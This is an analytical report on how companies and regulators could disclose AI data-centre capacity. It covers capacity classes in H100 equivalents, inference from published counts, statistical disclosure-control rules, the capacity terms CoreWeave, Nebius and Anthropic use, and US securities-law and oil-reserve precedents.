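Satellite images and permits let outsiders estimate a site's power fairly well, but they rarely show how many chips it holds or who made them, and owners often don't publish this information. A company that won't publish an exact count can still publish a capacity class, a fixed range such as 100,000 to 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The width of the range should depend on what an exact count would reveal, and to whom.

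### What an exact count reveals

Suppose the owner of the example campus announced that its two operational buildings hold 115,000 chips, all from one maker. The maker already knows how many chips it sold, but it would learn that the owner has no other chips to fall back on. It would then have less reason to offer a discount. Competing chip makers would learn how much business they could win.

Anyone who knows how many chips a contract covers and how much the customer pays can calculate the price per chip. According to SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, which is roughly $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour. Cloud companies that want Anthropic's business now know what price to beat, and SpaceX's other customers know what price to ask for. The calculation is accurate only if the count and the payment cover the same contract. Anthropic's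 own announcement, which State of AI lists, covered only the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, and dividing the payment by that number would give $7.78 an hour, which is too high.

The same division works for purchases. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus in March 2025 at $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips. They estimated the cost from general data on AI hardware, so the result mostly reflects their assumptions. Dividing the company's actual spending by the chip count would show the discount the company negotiated.

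Readers can work out how fast chips are arriving from two counts taken a few months apart. Oracle's 131,000 chips for Abilene in one quarter come to about 10,000 a week. State of AI lists a target of 450,000 for the campus, which would take about ten months to reach at that pace. OpenAI's competitors could plan around the estimated completion date.

Counts can also reveal information about customers. The small cloud company WhiteFiber has 2,096 chips on the way and has disclosed that 1,392 of them are assigned to a company called BaseTen in November 2026. Anyone who sells computing to BaseTen now knows the size and month of a competitor's delivery. A total alone can help test a rumour about a customer. The Wall Street Journal had reported a plan for ByteDance to use 36,000 chips at Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. In September 2026 Aolani announced that 22,000 new chips would bring its total to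 "over 48,000", so it had roughly 26,000 then. State of AI concluded that a cluster of 36,000 could not exist yet and removed it from its charts.

Finally, an accelerator count lets readers estimate the value of the equipment at a particular address. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the equipment in the two operational buildings would cost $5.2 billion, or about $45,000 for each chip and its share of the other equipment. A single rack of 72 chips would be worth more than $3 million.

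### The security argument

Thieves, saboteurs and foreign intelligence services could use a list of where the most valuable chips are. The list would add little for a large campus, whose location is easy to find, but an exact count for each building would still help an attacker choose the one with the newest chips.

Small sites have more to lose from disclosure, because a site with 1,000 H100e is hard to tell from an ordinary building and its location may be secret. Security concerns therefore support withholding addresses for small sites and accelerator counts for individual buildings, but they are a weak reason to withhold the total for a campus that everyone can see.

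The argument also applies to governments that collect the figures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through its hardware, warns that reports on companies' use of computing would be strategically and commercially sensitive, so compulsory reporting could undermine its own aims. A foreign government that stole a national database would learn every company's capacity at once. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed that companies report large computing clusters, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked the bureau to state in the rule how it would protect the data.

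### The competition argument

An exact accelerator count can help competitors, suppliers and customers bargain better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, rate data on how AI companies divide their computing between activities as highly sensitive, because it shows both their resources relative to competitors and the productivity of their research. They note that in 2024 many leading AI companies stopped disclosing how much computing they used for the main stage of training. A chip count reveals less than data on how computing is divided, because it shows a company's resources but not its research productivity.

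Some companies evidently think the disadvantages of disclosing exact counts are tolerable. Elon Musk gave the count at Colossus 2 as 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. The cloud company Lambda and the trading firm Jane Street have published counts for their own clusters. Public supercomputing centres routinely publish exact numbers, but they have no competitors to worry about. State of AI could find no counts for the chips that the largest cloud companies rent out by the hour. The published counts are a skewed sample, because a company can choose to disclose a count when it makes the company look good.

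The competition argument weakens with time, since a year-old count reveals little about the next delivery or price negotiation. The security argument weakens much more slowly because the buildings stay where they are. Delaying publication therefore addresses the competition concern well but the security concern poorly.

### Secrecy and inflated claims

Critics reply that secrecy mostly protects companies from embarrassment. In the EU, operators file energy and water figures for each data centre, but the public sees only national and EU totals. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) quotes Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's energy use, as saying that the industry has "a real interest in keeping the numbers hidden". SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites research by the think tank Leitmotiv, which found that Dutch data centres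 use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved.

Low use may mean that a site is still filling up or that the request for it was inflated. Outsiders cannot tell which without figures for each site.

Schmidt and Joyner report that European Commission officials fear operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures. Yet only 36 per cent of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, even though site figures were kept secret. The share might have been lower without secrecy, but secrecy has clearly not persuaded the rest to report. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar, told the journalists that officials should decide case by case what to protect. For AI sites, that approach would favour publishing megawatts, project stages and dates, and protecting chip models and prices.

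Reporting a class only partly answers the objection. The owner of a site with 110,000 H100e could publish a class of 100,000 to 300,000 and let readers assume the count is near the top, but it could not claim 400,000. Even this limit depends on everyone using the same class boundaries. If the owner of the example campus could choose its own range, it might describe its 287,000 H100e as "250,000 to 750,000", and headlines would use the larger number, as they do with "up to".

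### Existing size classes

No one appears to have published a proposal for publicly reporting chip counts in broad classes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States, but the registry would serve officials rather than the public.

The closest precedent is the *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers AI models rather than chips. The form asks for the same fact at different levels of precision, depending on who will read it. The EU's AI Office can request the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) to two significant figures. National authorities and companies that build on the model get one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion. For training computation, the AI Office gets two significant figures and national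 authorities get only the order of magnitude.

The EU also uses two sizes, measured in H100e, for the sites it plans to support. An "AI factory" has up to 25,000 H100e and a "gigafactory" has at least 100,000 (Sieker 2025, *Built for Purpose?*). These are targets for a building programme and were not meant to classify every site, so they leave a gap between 25,000 and 100,000, and gigafactories have no upper limit. The example campus's two operational buildings would count as a gigafactory, and so would a site ten times as large.

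A reporting scheme needs classes with no gaps between them. The next table lists proposed classes, each about three times as large as the one below it. The middle column gives the IT power each class would need with the example campus's chips.

| Class (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Sites in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | Under 7 | Most small commercial clusters |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 7 to 21 | The largest EU AI factories |
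| 30,000 to 100,000 | 21 to 70 | Google's first Omaha building |
| 100,000 to 300,000 | 70 to 209 | The smallest EU gigafactories; the example campus on 30 September 2026 |
| 300,000 to 1 million | 209 to 696 | Colossus 2 in April 2026; the example campus on 31 December 2026 |
| 1 to 3 million | 696 to 2,088 | The example campus when complete |
| 3 to 10 million | 2,088 to 6,960 | Stargate New Mexico, as projected for the end of 2028 |

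The record for a single site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the largest site moves up about one class a year. The scheme will therefore need a new top class every year or two.

Counts reported in classes also need the same fixed divisor as exact counts. Sieker gives the H100's rating with sparsity, 4 quadrillion operations per second. Dividing by that rating would cut the example campus's December total from 431,000 H100e to about 216,000 and move it into a lower class.

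### Publishing less than the exact count

Companies already give inexact accelerator counts. "Over 48,000" gives only a lower limit, and Deutsche Telekom's "up to 10,000" gives only an upper one. Reporting the count as a broad class gives readers both limits.

The example campus's 287,000 H100e rounds to 290,000 with two significant figures and 300,000 with one. Rounding to two figures hides almost nothing. Rounding to one protects companies unevenly, because it hides less as the leading digit gets larger. A published 300,000 could mean 250,000 to 350,000, which is up to 17 per cent either way, while a published 900,000 would be within 6 per cent of the true count. Classes whose limits increase by a constant factor avoid this problem.

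**A single total across chip types.** A company publishes only the total H100e of all its chips. A cloud company with 80,000 H100s, 40,000 B200s and 20,000 of AMD's MI300X would report 206,000 H100e, counting the B200 at 2.5 and the MI300X at 1.3. A company with only 82,400 B200s would report the same number. The supplier mix is hard to infer from the total alone. If the company also publishes its megawatts, readers can divide H100e by megawatts to see roughly which generation of chips a site uses, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

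**Regional totals.** China's official statistics combine all operators in a region into one figure in exaflops. According to Li and colleagues, officials check the exact reports behind this figure by randomly inspecting at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities also look at electricity and data-traffic meters. The researchers judge the total to be stable and hard to manipulate, but say it shows only how much computing a region has, not where any of it is free. Regional totals also don't show which company controls the computing.

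**Delayed publication.** Delaying publication protects information about deliveries and recent deals, but makes a figure less useful to everyone. If the owner of the example campus published September's figure of 287,000 H100e two quarters late, at the end of March 2027, the campus would have 431,000 by then. The published figure would be a third too low and already at the age limit for a campus. The longest reasonable delay for a capacity figure is about one quarter.

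Under confidential filing, companies give exact figures to an official body, which publishes only combined results. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop such a system for data on AI companies' use of computing, possibly with industry-wide results. The EU already has one for data centres, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*. For each country, the EU publishes the number of reporting data centres, their total installed IT power, and how many fall into each of five size classes.

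The EU's classes would not work for AI sites. The top class starts at 10 megawatts of IT power, a tenth of the IT power of one building at the example campus, so every large AI site in Europe falls into it. The boundaries make more sense for ordinary data centres, whose energy use and sustainability the regulation is meant to track.

Confidential filing protects companies best against competitors and gives officials the best data, but the public has to trust the official body, and one leak exposes every company. It also works well with public classes. A company could publish its class and file its exact count with officials, who could check that the count falls within the class.

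### The example campus in a class

On 30 September 2026, the example campus's two operational buildings have 287,000 H100e, so the owner would publish the class "100,000 to 300,000". An outside estimate that identified the chips correctly and was accurate to within a factor of 1.4 would put the total between 205,000 and 402,000.

On its own, the class is less precise than the outside estimate, because its upper limit is three times its lower limit, while the estimate's is about twice. Combining the two narrows the count to between 205,000 and 300,000, which removes slightly more than half of the estimate's range. The class also gives the reader a statement that the owner can be held to, which an outside estimate cannot.

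The reported class would not reveal every mistake. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the buildings held H100s would estimate 164,000 H100e from their 200 megawatts. That estimate falls in the same class as the true figure, so the owner's report would appear to confirm it.

A competitor, like any other reader, learns only that the total is at most 300,000. That could be as few as 40,000 of the example campus's chips or as many as 300,000 H100s. Even if the competitor knew that the equipment cost $5.2 billion, it could only place the price per chip between $17,000 and $130,000, a range too wide to be useful in a negotiation.

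That protection weakens as the competitor learns more. If it knew the site's exact megawatts and guessed the chip model correctly, it could calculate the count of 115,000 chips without the class. Outsiders such as Epoch AI make guesses of this kind, and the class hides the count only where they have not already worked it out.

### How classes and totals leak

A class reveals the most when a site's total crosses a boundary. By 31 December the example campus's third building is operational, the total is 431,000 H100e, and the class changes to "300,000 to 1 million". Satellite images show that all three buildings are identical. If two of them have less than 300,000 H100e and three have at least 300,000, each must have between 100,000 and 150,000. A competitor can now infer that September's total was between 200,000 and 300,000, even without another estimate.

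A competitor can also infer the generation of the chips by combining the reported accelerator class with the site's published power. If the owner has published 100 megawatts per building, the competitor can calculate that the site has between 1,000 and 1,500 H100e per megawatt. H100s would give only about 820 per megawatt, so the chips must be newer.

A smaller delivery would reveal more. If the class had changed after a delivery of 10,000 chips (25,000 H100e), a competitor who knew about the delivery could place the earlier total between 275,000 and 300,000 H100e. Publishing classes only at quarter-ends helps, because several deliveries may fall between two reports. Delaying the new class until the site is well past the boundary would hide the crossing better, but the published class would be false in the meantime. Accepting the leak is probably better, since even the fastest-growing sites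 cross only about one boundary a year.

A published total for a region can reveal an individual company's accelerator count. If only two companies have chips there, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data*, a technical introduction to the subject, calls such a company an "internal attacker" because it uses its own entry in the table to find another company's.

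The EU's published figures could reveal a single owner's data. The European Commission publishes averages for a type or size of data centre only if at least three data centres contributed to them, but the regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total installed IT power. The minimum also counts data centres rather than companies, so a single owner could meet it if the three buildings with power at the example campus counted as separate data centres.

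If one company is much larger than the others in its region, the regional total will be close to that company's own count, however many other companies there are. This is especially likely in AI computing, because a single campus can hold most of the chips in a state or a small country.

### Suppression and dominance rules

Statistical offices have dealt with the same problem for decades, since they publish industry totals for places where one factory may account for most of the output. They withhold any total that fails a test. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, guidance from Ireland's statistics office, lists three of the common tests.

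Under the minimum frequency rule, a publisher withholds a total with too few contributors, often fewer than three. Under the (n, k) dominance rule, as the US Census Bureau describes it, the publisher withholds a total if the largest n contributors account for more than k per cent of it. Under the p% rule, the publisher withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p per cent.

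The next table applies the rules to two invented regions with three companies each. Company A owns the example campus. The (n, k) rule uses n = 1 and k = 60, and the p% rule uses p = 10.

| | Region with one dominant company | Balanced region |
|---|---|---|
| Company A (H100e) | 287,000 | 287,000 |
| Company B | 60,000 | 250,000 |
| Company C | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| **Total** | **367,000** | **737,000** |
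| At least three contributors? | Pass | Pass |
| A's share of the total | 78%: fail | 39%: pass |
| Total minus B's own figure | 307,000 | 487,000 |
| How far this overstates A | 7%: fail | 70%: pass |

In the first region, company B can subtract its own capacity from the total and estimate A's to within 7 per cent, even though three companies contributed. A rule based only on the number of companies would have allowed the total to be published. In the second region, the same subtraction gives B a figure for A that is 70 per cent too high, which is less accurate than a satellite estimate.

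Statistical offices often keep the values of k and p secret, because readers who knew them could infer more about individual companies from a published total, which must have passed the test. If readers knew that k was 60, they could work out from the balanced region's total that no company there had more than 442,000 H100e.

These rules assume that a company knows its own figure and little about the others, which is too optimistic for AI computing. Suppose company B in the balanced region has an outside estimate of C's capacity that is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, or between 143,000 and 280,000. Subtracting that range and its own 250,000 from the total leaves between 207,000 and 344,000 for A. A direct outside estimate of A would have run up to 402,000, so the published total narrows B's estimate. A body that published AI computing totals would therefore need a stricter threshold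 than one that published factory totals.

Withholding one total may not be enough to hide it. Suppose a country has the two regions in the table and a third with 500,000 H100e. If officials withhold the first region's 367,000 but publish the other two totals and the national total of 1,604,000, anyone can recover the missing figure by subtraction. To prevent this, the Census Bureau withholds additional figures, called complementary suppressions, and leaves higher-level totals unchanged. If officials also withheld the third region's total, readers could work out only that the two withheld totals sum to 867,000, but they would lose a figure that was safe to publish on its own.

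The Census Bureau sometimes prints a range instead of leaving a blank. For the first region, the range could be "300,000 to 1 million", from which Company B could deduce only that A and C together have between 240,000 and 940,000. This is a good use of classes because readers get an order of magnitude instead of nothing. Officials would still have to withhold a second region's count, or readers could work out the first region's exact count from the national total.

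Officials could also add noise, as the Census Bureau does, by changing each company's figure slightly before adding them up. Suppose they raised A and C by 10 per cent and lowered B by 10 per cent. The balanced region's total would be about 761,000, which is 3 per cent too high, because the changes partly cancel out. The dominated region's total would be about 392,000, or 7 per cent too high, because A's change outweighs the others. The total is therefore distorted most where one company dominates and most needs its figure hidden. Investors would probably dislike the method, since nobody could match the published total to audited figures.

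All of these methods work better with more companies. Few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so officials may not be able to safely publish totals for any area smaller than a country, and in a small country even the national total may fail the tests.

### Wide or narrow classes

A narrower class is more useful to every reader, including competitors. The next table shows four versions of the example campus's September figure. The second column combines each version with the outside estimate of 205,000 to 402,000. The third column shows what a competitor could calculate if the owner also published the buildings' 200 megawatts of IT power.

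| Published figure (H100e) | Range left after the outside estimate | H100e per megawatt | Could the chips be H100s (820 per megawatt)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 205,000 to 402,000 | 500 to 5,000 | Yes |
| 100,000 to 300,000 | 205,000 to 300,000 | 500 to 1,500 | Yes |
| 250,000 to 300,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1,250 to 1,500 | No |
| 287,000 | 287,000 | 1,435 | No |

The widest class adds nothing to what a satellite estimate shows. The third version is narrow enough to rule out the older chips, which gives a competitor most of what it needs to calculate the chip count and then the price. The class of 100,000 to 300,000 gives readers some new information without revealing the generation of the chips, at least until the site's count crosses a class boundary.

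An exact accelerator count helps shareholders value a site more accurately, but they lose money if suppliers use it to charge the company more. Rents and building costs depend mainly on megawatts, so exact IT power and a broad class should be enough for most shareholders. A lender that accepts the chips as security needs to know the exact number and model, and it can demand a list as a condition of the loan.

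Grid operators need exact megawatts, so a class of either width is no use to them. With the example campus's chips, 100,000 to 300,000 H100e could mean about 90 to 270 megawatts of facility power, which is too wide a range for sizing a substation.

Regulators need the most precise counts, but only near certain thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100e. Reporting that a company has 1 to 3 million H100e would not show whether it could carry out such a run. Officials could put a class boundary at the threshold, but companies would then have a reason to stay just below it. Having companies file exact figures confidentially avoids both problems.

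National totals calculated from classes are also imprecise, because the uncertainty adds up. If ten companies each had a site like the example campus, their published classes would give a total of between 1 and 3 million H100e. With the exact filings, officials could publish 2.9 million without revealing any one company's count.

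## Capacity figures in company filings

Listed companies rarely publish accelerator counts, exact or in classes. Most report capacity in megawatts, using terms each company chooses, so an investor comparing two companies has to work out what each term covers.

### Active and contracted power at CoreWeave

CoreWeave, a US company that rents out Nvidia chips, publishes two capacity figures every quarter. The year-end figures in the table come from its annual filings, including the *2025 Annual Report*. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) gives the June figures, and the latest figures are from CoreWeave's third-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026).

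| Date | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Over 360 MW | About 1.3 GW |
| 31 December 2025 | Over 850 MW | About 3.1 GW |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.5 GW | About 3.7 GW |
| 30 September 2026 | Over 1.7 GW | Over 4.6 GW |

The annual report's description of the business uses both terms without defining them. A press release attached to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) in February has a footnote defining "revenue backlog" and a table reconciling adjusted profit with the audited accounts, but it doesn't define the megawatt figures. Readers therefore can't tell whether a building becomes active when it gets power, when its chips pass their tests or when a customer starts paying. CoreWeave also doesn't specify there whether the megawatts are IT power or facility power.

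CoreWeave's 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power probably include its 850 megawatts of active power, though the annual report is ambiguous. The letter to shareholders at the front of the report sets a goal of adding more than 5 gigawatts to reach "8 plus gigawatts of active power by 2030", and 5 plus 3.1 is 8.1. But the report also describes the 3.1 gigawatts as capacity that CoreWeave expects to deploy "over future periods", which suggests that the 850 megawatts are extra.

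CoreWeave also uses "contracted" for power it has secured, whether or not it has a customer for that power. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave (2025) said that more than 1 GW of its 2.9 GW of contracted power was still available to sell.

CoreWeave used to report GPU counts as well as power. Its filing for 2024 listed more than 250,000 GPUs alongside the 360 megawatts. The matching passage for 2025 gives 43 data centres and 850 megawatts but no GPU count, and the highlights of the third-quarter 2026 results don't include one either. Investors can still estimate the total at the end of 2025 by assuming that the older chips are all still in use and that each new chip needs 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the servers and other equipment, as at the example campus. The 490 megawatts added in 2025 would then supply about 280,000 more chips if active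 power means IT power, or about 200,000 if it means facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The total would be between 450,000 and 530,000.

An old chip count can be misleading without a precise date. A company history published by the Senate Commerce Committee lists CoreWeave as having 17,000 GPUs and about 10 megawatts "by 2023". CoreWeave's annual report gives about 70 megawatts for the end of 2023, so the history's figures are probably for the start of that year.

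### Nebius's third term

Nebius, an Amsterdam company in the same business, also reports "connected" power. On a call in August 2025, it described this as power that is "either active or ready for GPU deployment", according to a transcript from Fintool (2025). On its next call, Nebius (2025) said that connected "means fully built". Both descriptions fit a building that has power but no chips, so connected power covers both the energised and operational stages.

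Nebius acknowledges a delay between connecting power and earning revenue from it. Andrey Korolenko, its chief product and infrastructure officer, told analysts in August 2026 that the company still has to commission the data centre, build the network and clusters, install its software and bring in customers, which takes a few months, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%*. If commissioning comes after connection, the description "fully built" was overstated.

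The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group Reports 454% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* (2026) explains that contracted power at Nebius means sites with land and power commitments. In November 2025, Nebius expected to have 2.5 gigawatts contracted and 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt connected by the end of 2026. By August 2026 it had doubled its forecast for contracted power to 5 gigawatts but left its forecast for connected power unchanged, so the increase was not a sign of faster growth in connected power in 2026. Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom* reports that almost all of the 5 gigawatts should come online over the following three to three and a half years. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports 4 gigawatts contracted in the third quarter and says that some capacity from outside suppliers had slipped to the first half of 2027.

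Contracted power can also include both sites a company owns and sites it leases. Converge Digest's *Nebius Targets 4 GW of AI Infrastructure Capacity* (2026) reports that in the spring more than 75 per cent of Nebius's contracted power came from sites it owned. At these sites Nebius doesn't depend on a landlord to finish construction on time, but it has to pay for the buildings itself.

The next table applies each term to the example campus, in IT power.

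| Term | Buildings it would cover | Example campus |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted (both companies) | Any building with a power agreement, at any stage | 800 to 1,000 MW |
| Connected (Nebius) | Energised and operational | 300 MW |
| Active (both companies) | Operational, and perhaps the half-filled building | 200 to 300 MW |

The contracted figure is uncertain because a planned building can have a power agreement but lack only a permit. If either company means facility power, its figures would be 30 per cent higher.

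### Revenue per megawatt

The definition of active power affects how investors value CoreWeave. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, pointed out that its annualised revenue per average active megawatt had fallen over the year to $9.2 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave's own figures give about $10.3 million for the third quarter of 2025. Yet its executives said they had raised prices by 25 per cent in July and another 10 per cent later in the quarter.

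Both can be true. Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from multi-year contracts at older prices. The ratio would also fall if CoreWeave counts megawatts as active before customers pay for them, because a fast-growing company always has some new buildings that are not yet earning revenue. If a tenth of the active megawatts were not yet earning revenue in 2026, and all of them were earning it a year earlier, that alone would explain almost the whole decline. Chanos's criticism is much stronger if "active" means "billing", and nothing in the results release shows whether it does.

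Comparing companies is harder still. Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said in August that a megawatt of deployed capacity earns $20 million to $25 million a year on medium-term leases, and twice that on leases of up to six months. The medium-term figure is more than double CoreWeave's $9.2 million. Newer contracts probably account for some of the difference, but a narrower definition of the megawatt could also contribute.

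### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published less about its physical capacity in the prospectus for its first public share sale than in an announcement six months earlier. In the April announcement, it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Outsiders could estimate the power from this because it gave a chip model, a minimum number and a stage. The October prospectus names four chip families but gives neither the share of each nor a total in gigawatts. It also redacts one total for the company's commitments.

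The prospectus gives its figures in dollars. Besides the terms of the SpaceX agreement, it shows about $321 billion of leases that have not yet begun. US accounting rules require tenants to disclose significant leases of this kind. A lease begins when the landlord makes the property or equipment available for use, so accountants already separate capacity that a company has signed for from capacity that it can use.

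However, a dollar total is a poor substitute for a capacity figure in gigawatts. If the $321 billion were all rent for buildings at the price in Hut 8's Texas lease, about $28 million per megawatt over 15 years, it would cover 11.5 gigawatts. If it paid for both buildings and chips on five-year leases, at the $14 billion per gigawatt per year that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, it would cover 4.6 gigawatts. An investor can't choose between these estimates without knowing how much of the total is for chips.

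Anthropic had reasons to be less specific in October. Its mix of chips would interest every supplier it negotiates with, and mistakes in a prospectus carry heavier legal penalties than mistakes in an announcement.

### What US securities law requires

No US rule specifically requires a company to publish its capacity in gigawatts. General disclosure rules apply, and most of them depend on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that may never happen is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. The example campus's two planned buildings might be material to an owner with no other property but trivial to Amazon, even though their chance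 of completion is the same.

A company can usually stay silent about a material fact unless a rule requires it to speak, but it can't mislead investors by telling only part of the truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the main anti-fraud rule covers such half-truths but not pure omissions. Silence about capacity is therefore safer than a vague figure. If the owner of the example campus reported "1.3 gigawatts of capacity" with 200 megawatts running, it would risk a lawsuit that it would avoid by reporting nothing. The rule is stricter for registration statements, the filings that contain a prospectus. Investors can sue if one omits a material fact that the law required it to include, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was innocent.

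In January 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued guidance on performance measures that are not part of the accounts. It applies to management's discussion of results, the part of a filing where executives explain the numbers. A company that uses such a measure there should generally provide:

- a clear definition and the method of calculation;
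- the reason the measure is useful to investors;
- how management uses it.

A company should also consider whether investors need to know the important assumptions behind a measure it reports. If it changes the method, it may have to explain the change and its effect. These expectations apply well to capacity reported in megawatts. CoreWeave's annual report explains that power limits growth and that large blocks of it are critical for its biggest customers, but its discussion of power capacity falls short because it doesn't define the measure.

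The owner of the example campus could meet all three in a few lines. It would report 200 megawatts of operational IT power on 30 September 2026, counting only buildings whose chips are all installed and tested. It would add that customers pay only for tested chips, and that managers use the figure to decide how much capacity they can sell.

The SEC is stricter about financial measures. Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026), in *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era*, explain that a company that publishes an adjusted profit must also show the nearest standard accounting figure and reconcile the two. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported $66.8 billion of backlog, by its own definition, and $60.7 billion of "remaining performance obligations", which accounting rules define. Investors can therefore see that CoreWeave's own estimates added $6.1 billion. They cannot check its 3.1 gigawatts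 in the same way, because there is no standard accounting figure for power capacity.

CoreWeave's February press release was "furnished" to the SEC, not "filed". One section of the law that lets investors sue over false filings therefore does not apply to it, although the general ban on fraud does. The annual report, which was filed, repeats the year-end megawatts.

Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't show that the company knew it was false. This "safe harbour" covers CoreWeave's expectation of more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026, but not statements of present fact, such as the 1.7 gigawatts already active. CoreWeave's third-quarter release lists "our contracted power" among its forward-looking statements,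 although the amount of power it has signed for is a fact and only the timing of its arrival is a forecast.

The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings and never limits lawsuits by the SEC. Anthropic's October prospectus therefore had no such protection for forecasts of capacity in gigawatts, although courts may still dismiss a claim over a forecast that came with specific enough warnings. Congress excluded these offerings because a company selling shares for the first time has no public record against which to judge its promises. The exclusion may lead first-time sellers to publish no forecast.

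Companies may also redact terms from important contracts they file as exhibits, without asking the SEC first, if the terms are not material and the company normally keeps them confidential. They must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text. This rule is much better suited to a price per chip or a delivery schedule than to a total for commitments, because the amount a company must spend on computing is likely to matter to its shareholders. Anthropic's best defence for withholding such a total would be that the lease total and the SpaceX terms already give investors most of the information they need.

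### Global Crossing and the sale of capacity

Investors have been misled about capacity before. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and some sold network capacity to each other. If two carriers each sold the other 20 years of network capacity for $100 million, the payments would cancel out and no outside customer would have bought anything. Under standard accounting, each carrier would normally record $5 million of revenue a year from the sale. But some carriers also published "cash revenue", which counted the whole payment at once, so each could show $100 million of new business.

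Global Crossing, which built one of the largest of these networks, went bankrupt in 2002. The SEC later alleged that the company's filings had not adequately disclosed that some of its capacity deals were "reciprocal in nature", or how much its results depended on them. Connor and colleagues report that the company settled a shareholder lawsuit for $325 million. They stress that the SEC's complaint was about what the company had told investors, and that regulators did not ban such deals afterwards.

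Connor and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, where the deals often involve three or more companies. A chipmaker may invest in an AI developer, which rents computing from a cloud company, which buys the chipmaker's chips. Two shareholder lawsuits against Oracle in early 2026 already concern disclosure about AI infrastructure, though they focus on Oracle's debts and spending, and one also covers its reliance on OpenAI.

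The Global Crossing precedent applies only partly to capacity figures. The company's cables existed, and the SEC alleged deception about who was buying capacity on them. An investor misled by "contracted power" may instead be counting on buildings that do not exist yet. Both problems can occur together. If two cloud companies each reserved 100 megawatts from the other, both could announce a new customer, and a list of operational buildings would not show that neither had found a customer outside the pair. Along with project stages, companies therefore need to disclose who the customer is, or at least whether it is also a supplier or a shareholder.

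### Oil and mineral reserves

Oil companies and miners also own assets that will take years to produce anything, and the SEC requires them to report those assets by stage.

Oil and gas companies must disclose their proved reserves, the quantities they can expect with reasonable certainty to produce profitably under existing conditions. If a company estimates by probability, there must be at least a 90 per cent chance that it will recover that much or more. Proved reserves are classed as developed if they can come from existing wells or need only equipment that costs little compared with a new well, and as undeveloped if they need new wells or major spending. In general, a company can count oil at an undrilled site only if it has adopted a plan to drill there within five years.

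In an SEC filing, an oil and gas company may disclose probable and possible reserves as well as proved ones. There must be at least a 50 per cent chance of recovering the total of proved and probable reserves, and at least a 10 per cent chance of recovering the total once possible reserves are added. The company generally can't give quantities for anything less certain.

Mining companies follow reporting rules that became compulsory for financial years starting in 2021. A mineral resource is a deposit with reasonable prospects of being mined profitably. It becomes a mineral reserve only after a study shows that mining it would be economic, given factors such as permits, processing and infrastructure. Inferred resources, the least certain class, can't be converted directly into reserves. Companies must report resources separately from reserves so that readers don't count the same ore twice.

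A "qualified person" has to support these mining figures, meaning someone with at least five years of relevant experience and good standing in a recognised professional body. The person can be an employee, but the company must file a summary of the technical work when it first reports a material deposit.

Compulsory definitions don't prevent false figures. In 2004 the oil company Shell admitted that it had overstated its proved reserves. The SEC put the excess at 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent, or about 23 per cent, and Shell paid it a penalty of $120 million. Some of the excess came from the Gorgon gas field off Australia, which Shell had counted as proved before committing to develop it. Because the rules defined "proved", regulators could show that the figure was wrong. They would have much more trouble showing that a company had overstated its "contracted power".

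### Applying reserve rules to a data centre

The oil thresholds can be applied to the example campus, using the invented completion chances from earlier. If setbacks stop the least advanced buildings first, the campus has a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least 600 megawatts, a 50 per cent chance of at least 800 and a 20 per cent chance of all 1,000.

| Oil category | Buildings | IT power (MW) |
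|---|---|---|
| Proved developed | Two operational | 200 |
| Proved undeveloped | One energised, three under construction | 400 |
| Probable | Two approved | 200 |
| Possible | Two planned | 200 |

The half-filled building counts as undeveloped because its missing chips are a major expense. At Epoch AI's prices, those chips and their servers would cost about $1.3 billion, a third of the cost of the whole building.

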